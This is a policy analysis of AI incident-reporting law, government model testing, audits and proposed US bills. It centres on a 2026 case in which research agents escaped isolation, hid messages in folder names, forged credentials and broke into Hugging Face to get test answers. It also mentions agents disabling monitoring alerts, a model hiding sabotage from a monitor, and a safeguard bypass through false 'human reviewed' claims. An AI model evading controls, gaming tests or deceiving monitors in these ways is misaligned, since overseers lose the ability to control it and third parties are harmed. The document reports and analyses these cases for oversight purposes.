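| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No, if property damage exceeds $1 billion |
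| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

Under the clause on model weights, a developer would not have to report the theft of even the world's most capable model to California until someone was injured. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the injury condition to late amendments. A California State Senate press release about the bill had given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning injury.

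The law's whistleblower section has a slightly wider definition, under which damage to property is enough when the incident involves model weights. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't require the company to report anything.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the 24-hour rule has a gap, because it covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to hurt people, the loss of control doesn't meet that definition until someone is hurt. Before then, the 24-hour rule would apply only if the event met another clause of the definition, such as the one on deception.

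Members of the public can also report incidents, through a portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The victim of a break-in could alert the state without waiting for the developer. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the training runs were supposed to keep the AI agents (models working through long tasks on their own) apart from each other and off the internet. The agents found ways around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), which is also the source of most of the dates below.

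| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet |
| Late May | One OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| July 4 and 5 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | After OpenAI's repairs, agents regain internet access and start leaving messages again |
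| July 10 to 12 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents broke in to get answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the break-in. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol itself also took part, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

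Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor of AI incidents and hazards, classed the breach as direct harm to property. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. By ordinary standards, the breach was an incident rather than a near miss.

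Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts ten days from the start of the break-in on July 11 to OpenAI's disclosure. Eight of those days had passed before OpenAI's security alert, so most of the delay came from slow detection. Once OpenAI realized Hugging Face was involved, it went public within about a day.

How OpenAI discovered the incident is in dispute. In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's monitoring therefore either detected the activity late or might not have detected it without Hugging Face's help.

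More seriously, OpenAI admits in its account that the team that noticed the forbidden activity in late May did not make its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. Those leaders allowed the hacking tests to resume. The team's information might have prevented the break-in if the leaders had understood it.

### Why California required no report

The state said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's wording supports most of that conclusion:

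1. **Model weights.** The agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Even if that had let them reach a model's weights, nobody died or suffered an injury as a result.
2. **Catastrophe.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two kinds of conduct that the law names. But the harm was nowhere near the scale the law requires.
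3. **Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its models, but again nobody got hurt.
4. **Deception.** This clause requires no injury, so the case for a report depends on it.

The agents encoded messages in folder names and forged administrator credentials, which looks a lot like deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls. OpenAI could argue that this was ordinary hacking, because a forged credential fools a computer system rather than a person. The statute doesn't specify whether deception must fool a person.

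OpenAI might also rely on the exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior", since it had set the agents a hacking test and deliberately left out some of the safeguards that its public products have. But the exception fits badly, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit flaws in the software they were given, not whether they would attack its own systems.

The clause also requires the deception to show materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI described the break-in as a "warning shot" for the world and as evidence that AI agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the break-in revealed little about catastrophic risk.

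The state's conclusion is therefore sound for three of the clauses but debatable for the deception clause. A later event may fit that clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work rather than taking a test, the exception could not apply. OpenAI may have filed a report about them, but the public has no right to see it.

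### How other laws would have treated the break-in

If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, they probably would not have required a report either, because their definitions nearly match California's. Their shorter deadline of 72 hours applies only to incidents that must be reported.

If the break-in had qualified and the reporting period had started on July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 23 to report it in New York and until August 4 in California. OpenAI announced it publicly before either date. An official report might still have contained details that OpenAI left out of the announcement, although California's form requires very little information.

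The EU's Code of Practice is more likely to have required a report. The Code sets four deadlines, and the break-in fits the five-day one for serious cybersecurity breaches, which applies even if no one is hurt. If the five days are counted from July 20, a report would have been due on July 25.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act, which the Code is based on, covers incidents like this one. OpenAI never intended to put the main research model on the market, which supports the view that the Act does not apply. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and customers were already using it. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July for a missing report, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

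### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta, and on government systems

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure. In Anthropic's four cases, a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, so they did not need to deceive Anthropic to reach real systems. Even SB 53's clause on deception would therefore fit these cases poorly, although outsiders whose systems the models entered suffered the same kind of intrusion as Hugging Face.

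Some incidents have also involved government systems. The California Attorney General's Office lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the targets of OpenAI's agents, along with public information websites and databases of widely used code. In October, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications became the first case for a new federal task force (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). SB 53 probably would not cover a visa application from a model, because it injures nobody, but the government receiving it would still want to know.

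### California's investigation and lawsuit

California has had to use other legal powers to learn about these events. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Other states have jointly demanded information from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement used the word "released" for the experimental model, but the main model behind the break-in was for internal research only. The mistake matters because release triggers many reporting duties.

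Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He argues that the company's business practices are a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

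OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that followed the break-in. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research wrote an independent report on the models' behaviour, and OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face case is unusually detailed. These reports are a reasonable response to the charge that OpenAI hid the break-in, but they do not answer the complaint about the other losses of control.

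The case is at an early stage. Bonta could sue even though the state had decided no incident report was due, because the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance do not depend on SB 53's definition. But the lawsuit came four months after the break-in, and the state says it still lacks details that a reporting duty could have required within days.

### The federal early-warning system

The federal government responded in October through the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the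 technology. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including the control of models.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a reporting system for AI companies. Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. As described, the system would cover far more than SB 53 does, because a jailbreak could be reportable even if it led to no harm.

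No new law supports the system, and the task force did not discuss one at its first meeting. Its work builds on a voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September. A company that reported late would annoy powerful officials but would not break a federal reporting duty. Companies still have some reason to heed the warning, since other federal bodies can put pressure on them. Duball cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

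SB 53 could make a federal standard binding without an act of Congress, because Cal OES may accept equivalent federal guidance in place of California's own incident rules. A developer that chose to follow the guidance but failed to meet it would then violate California law. The task force would first have to write down what companies must report and when.

### How much to report

A wider reporting duty that covered near misses might have alerted officials well before July. An OpenAI agent first reached the internet on May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under such a duty, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether to report that incident, which could have brought the team's observations to the people in charge of security.

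Reporting the incident might also have achieved very little. OpenAI did not understand the significance of what it had seen, so its report might have been a few lines about agents leaving each other notes. An official with no access to the company's systems would have struggled to see the danger in that.

The other difficulty is the number of reports. Cal OES also handles earthquakes, fires and floods, and AI incidents are new to it. If five developers each lost control of their agents 80 times a year, they would send about eight reports a week. Staff could read that many short forms but could not investigate each event properly, and after months of harmless cases they might overlook a serious one. A duty to report every jailbreak would produce far more reports, since users of popular chatbots attempt them constantly.

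A threshold based on access to other people's systems would be easier to manage. Developers would report promptly whenever a model entered an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone got hurt. This would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four cases. By July 28, OpenAI had found that its models had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. Later discoveries would have added to the total, but a state office could handle that many reports.

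Companies could report near misses that stayed internal in a periodic summary, perhaps alongside the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers must already send to Cal OES. Officials could then look for patterns without treating every failed protection as an emergency. At least one large developer accepts that the present rules are too narrow. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

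Lowering the threshold would not speed up detection, because the state deadlines start only once a developer knows of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until July 20, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have required a report until July 21, the day the company disclosed the break-in publicly anyway.

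## Government testing and outside audits as alternatives to reporting

A company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI, for example, took more than a week to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials who don't want to depend on what a developer knows can test the model themselves or rely on an outside auditor to check whether the company's protections work. These approaches differ mainly in who controls the evidence.

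| | Developer's report | Government test | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The developer | The agency | The auditor, within limits set by a contract or a law |
| Who sees the raw results | The developer | The agency, and the developer if the agency shares them | The auditor and the developer |
| Who may publish | The developer | Depends on the agreement and on secrecy rules | Depends on the contract or the law |

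Who chooses the questions matters because a second tester will often think of something the first one didn't. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) elicited attacks from GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test had not.

Private evaluators such as METR often choose their own questions but have less control over what they publish. For example, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 before METR approved it.

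### CAISI's agreements with developers

The main US government tester is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

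Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Officials can therefore ask the model about weapons using classified information, which a company could not include in its own tests or publish. CAISI can also run the same test on models from several companies and compare them in ways that system cards rarely allow.

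SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards and found that an attacker could bypass them by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses. A system card written after such a fix could accurately describe the safeguards without mentioning that they had failed.

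CAISI's position is fragile, however. It has no permanent legal standing, and one director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its findings change what companies release, rather than on how many models it has tested. The count of 40 evaluations doesn't show whether any findings had that effect.

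Coverage was also incomplete. SecureWorld wrote in May that every major American developer was taking part, but Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route for government testing with an order on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government systems, decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".

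The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", which it and the government select together. These partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

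The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply with the order. The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

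The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline to take part and release its model anyway. The order gives the NSA no power to stop a release, even if the model does alarmingly well on the benchmark.

On August 3, the White House announced that the framework was final. An official said that the White House had met the deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the administration did not release the document, disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not released the document on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models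 remains hidden*).

Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark's questions, but there is much less reason for it in the rest of the framework, such as the rules on how officials must protect a company's model or what happens when the company disputes a result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It adds that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would make errors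 less likely but take a little longer, and the test results would still be classified.

The secrecy also creates a practical problem for developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that they may not know in advance whether a model crosses the threshold. A company planning a launch would have to ask the government before it knew whether its model was covered.

### Whether companies can refuse

Several reports suggest that these programmes are less voluntary than they look. CAISI announced its May agreements a day after the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request and launched it publicly 13 days later. By late July, it was still unclear whether the new framework was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier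 models* (Hess, 2026).

The government is also an important customer. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". SecureWorld reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". That dispute was not about testing, but it could affect how other companies deal with the government.

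Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks with broad participation to become a standard that companies feel they have to meet. It warns that companies that don't join may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation.

But high participation alone does not prove coercion, because companies also benefit from government testing. It makes them look responsible and lets them help shape what officials regard as safe. The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence of coercion, since OpenAI held back a finished product from most of its customers. It shows that a White House request can have much the same effect as a short licensing delay.

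Refusing would still not break any federal reporting law. Such a law would specify what companies had to hand over and let them challenge an excessive demand in court. Under informal pressure, a company has to guess the consequences of refusing, and the government can change its mind within weeks.

### British testing and the White House request

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Politico, that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official added that this had been its policy with every new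 frontier model, "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and said only a set of American organisations could use the model. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

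On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The White House had a reasonable security argument for testing first. If a new model can find flaws in government software, officials will want to repair them before more people can use the model. But the delay harmed safety, because AISI had been finding problems that mattered to Americans too, such as the unsanctioned actions that Claude Mythos 5 took during a hacking test. That case also shows that government tests can cause incidents.

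Britain had no legal right to insist on access, but the European Commission does under the AI Act. If the Commission had demanded access to a model that the White House wanted withheld, the developer would have risked a fine by refusing.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, which reports called xAI at the time and SpaceX later. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

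Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
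4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

At OpenAI, an internal team with a direct line to the board might have recognised the warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

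It also had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the task force that oversees it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | Commitment | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What the team may stop or delay |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the auditor must finish |
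| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | When all the controls must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether all six companies must meet the same standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company sees the review |

A company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards must be in place, so the auditor may at first have no definite standards to audit against. The companies could use the month to agree on the scope of the work, but they could also write the standards to match what they already do.

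The commitments are worded with varying strength. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies "committed" to having minimum standards, but that each one only "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the September accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, while the December statement describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls by inspecting records and trying to defeat the controls, but monitoring model safety sounds like continuous supervision, which would need far more staff and access.

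Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, not the government. Stan reported in October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. They can ask to see an audit, but the published commitments don't require a company to show it to them.

A company that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its controls could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

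### What an adequate audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, sets a much higher standard than the accord. It defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

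Hiring an auditor by December 31 meets this definition only if the auditor has a standard to audit against and enough access. An audit against vague standards would have the same problem as a vague safety framework.

Auditors can learn much more when they have good access. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses that no questionnaire would have revealed. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra and could conclude little from the low rates of misbehaviour it saw.

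Time inside the company also helps an auditor follow changes. Developers keep training their models and altering the software around them, so an audit finished in March may describe protections that no longer exist in June. An auditor who stays permanently or returns often could notice this. But an auditor who works alongside the same staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and the company could end the contract after an unwelcome finding. Financial audits have a similar weakness, since the audited company pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal avoids this dependence by using research centres that do not rely on developers for funding.

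An audit of procedures also has to include some testing by the auditor. If the auditor confirmed only that OpenAI runs its monitors as promised, the company would pass even though Astra had hidden most of its deliberate mistakes from one of those monitors.

Outsiders also need some information about an audit's result. Publishing the full audit could expose weaknesses to attackers, but the auditor could avoid this by publishing only the audit's scope, the access it received and its overall conclusion. If the company alone decides what to release, it will probably publish a favourable audit sooner than an unfavourable one.

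### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on the company's staff being willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely they could. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that on October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

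OpenAI said an investigation found that the three dismissed researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say publicly which information the researchers had mishandled. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also sent its staff a memo.

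The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

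The two accounts are partly compatible. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job, and he could still have shared something that a policy barred him from sharing. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by identifying the policy and describing in general terms what he had shared. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or punished a researcher for being too open with an evaluator.

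The dismissals may affect other staff in the same way whichever account is right. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a strong reason to say less. California's whistleblower protections would probably not protect employees who speak to METR, because they cover reports to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and METR is a private non-profit.

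An audit agreement could reduce this problem by stating in writing which staff may speak to the auditor, what they may share, and that the company will not punish them for honest answers. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. These monitors would need this protection even more than visiting evaluators, because they would rely on employees every day.

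### Whether a test or audit satisfies a reporting duty

None of these arrangements replaces a legally required report. A large developer could describe CAISI's involvement in its transparency report under SB 53. But a company that released a model without publishing a transparency report would break the law, even if it had given CAISI complete access to the model.

The federal arrangements also include nothing yet that California could accept in place of its own incident reporting. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the accord's four layers set incident-reporting rules for developers. The federal task force's planned early-warning system might qualify one day.

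Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and a company might hire the same firm for those audits and for its audit under the accord. The Illinois auditor will have a legal right of access, while the accord lets the company decide what access to give. A clean report to the board under the accord would therefore not satisfy the Illinois law unless the audit also covered everything that law requires.

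Outside testing counts for more in Europe, because a careful audit could supply some of the outside findings that belong in a Model Report. A classified NSA result probably could not be used this way, because the Code makes an exception for national security law. The AI Office might then receive a Model Report that omits the most demanding hacking test run on the model.

Federal testers can nevertheless learn things that a system card omits. They can see how a model answers without its safeguards, and they can do so before release, when the developer still has time to fix a problem. They can also learn about models that the company never releases, which a card for a public model need not mention.

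But a company still chooses which models to submit. OpenAI never intended to release the main research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the 30-day access period that precedes a release to trusted partners might never have started. OpenAI could have asked the government to assess the model during development, but only if the company had already recognised the danger.

The officials who run the tests are also different from those who receive the reports. CAISI could have detailed results for a model while Cal OES had only the developer's summary of the model's risks in internal use. NIST's announcement does not describe any arrangement for sending CAISI's results to the states.

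## What proposed laws would require beyond current practice

Federal testers can examine a model only if its developer agrees, and California must rely on the developer's own summary. Three proposals in Congress would give the government more power. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, after leading the original version with Representative Jay Obernolte in July 2026. Targeted News Service reported that Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

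*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent evaluators |
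| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | Set by the government | Approval needed for each release |
| Power over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model | No release without approval |

None of the three is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

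### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report at deployment and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, which has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also need a government-licensed evaluator. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

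The tiers would close part of the gap that SB 53 leaves for start-ups. A company with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in development costs over three years falls outside California's rules for large developers, but would count as large under FRONTIER. A company with no revenue could still spend $5 billion on a model without counting as large, because the definition also requires a minimum revenue. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

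### What FRONTIER would add to reports

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra already contains most of what FRONTIER's transparency report would require. The main addition would be a machine-readable version, so officials could compare reports using software. A developer that blacked out part of a report would also have to send the full version to the Commerce Department, while California only requires the developer to keep it.

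In other ways the July text is weaker than California's law. It lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could hide much of what outsiders want to know about safeguards. It also prohibits false statements in a transparency report only if the developer makes them knowingly.

Developers could delay publishing a report if they released a model confidentially for security reasons, provided the Commerce Department received the report by the day of that release. This exception might have applied to OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. In that case, officials would have received the report by June 26 and the public by the full launch on July 9.

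FRONTIER's rules on incidents go much further than SB 53's. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, or any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt. It would have to do so within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the incident had occurred. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified if the models involved were above the computing threshold. Many of the other losses of control described in California's complaint might also have qualified.

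The July text doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent that reached the internet for a few minutes before staff stopped it. The text also copies SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which may leave out models still in training.

The FRONTIER Act would allow higher fines for late reports than California law does. The maximum would be $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that published its transparency report 20 days late could owe up to $20 million.

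### FRONTIER's auditors and evaluators

Every large developer would have to hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own safety framework, however vague. A very large developer's licensed evaluator would judge whether the framework and the company's protections were good enough. The evaluator would look at internal use as well as public releases, and could see unredacted records, inspect systems and talk to staff.

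At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften a finding before officials saw it. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it was fixing any problems, and the evaluator would have another seven days to say whether the fixes were adequate.

If the evaluator later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to send a new report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the company to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and the order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

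An earlier draft of the bill had a slower process for blocking a model. A state or federal attorney general would have asked a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

No developer's current arrangements would satisfy these rules. The auditors promised under the White House accord will report to company boards, not to the government. METR's work inside Anthropic came closer to meeting the rules, but it was voluntary and covered only some of the monitoring systems.

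Trahan's revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, still relies on independent evaluators. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Currently, CAISI tests models only by agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic run their own checks before wide internal use.

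Models would also have to meet safety standards set by the government, so a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still fail.

The draft also addresses the pace of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues say no earlier bill had done directly. CAISI could require a company to set and keep limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

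A legal limit on the pace of research would be hard to enforce with today's measurements. If the limit were a doubling, Anthropic and CAISI could both cite METR's estimate for the company to support opposite conclusions. A limit on the computing power used to run research agents would be easier to check, but it would not account for gains from better agents.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, could have used such a rule to seek compensation from OpenAI.

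In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. It would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Because Maloy is a Republican, SAFE is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties.

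### Licences under the MONITOR Act

Companies can usually release a model unless someone stops them, but under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials with doubts about a model could withhold that approval, whereas under FRONTIER they would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before they could suspend the model.

Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A licensing law would make delays like GPT-5.6's compulsory. It could also give companies published criteria and a way to appeal, neither of which they have now.

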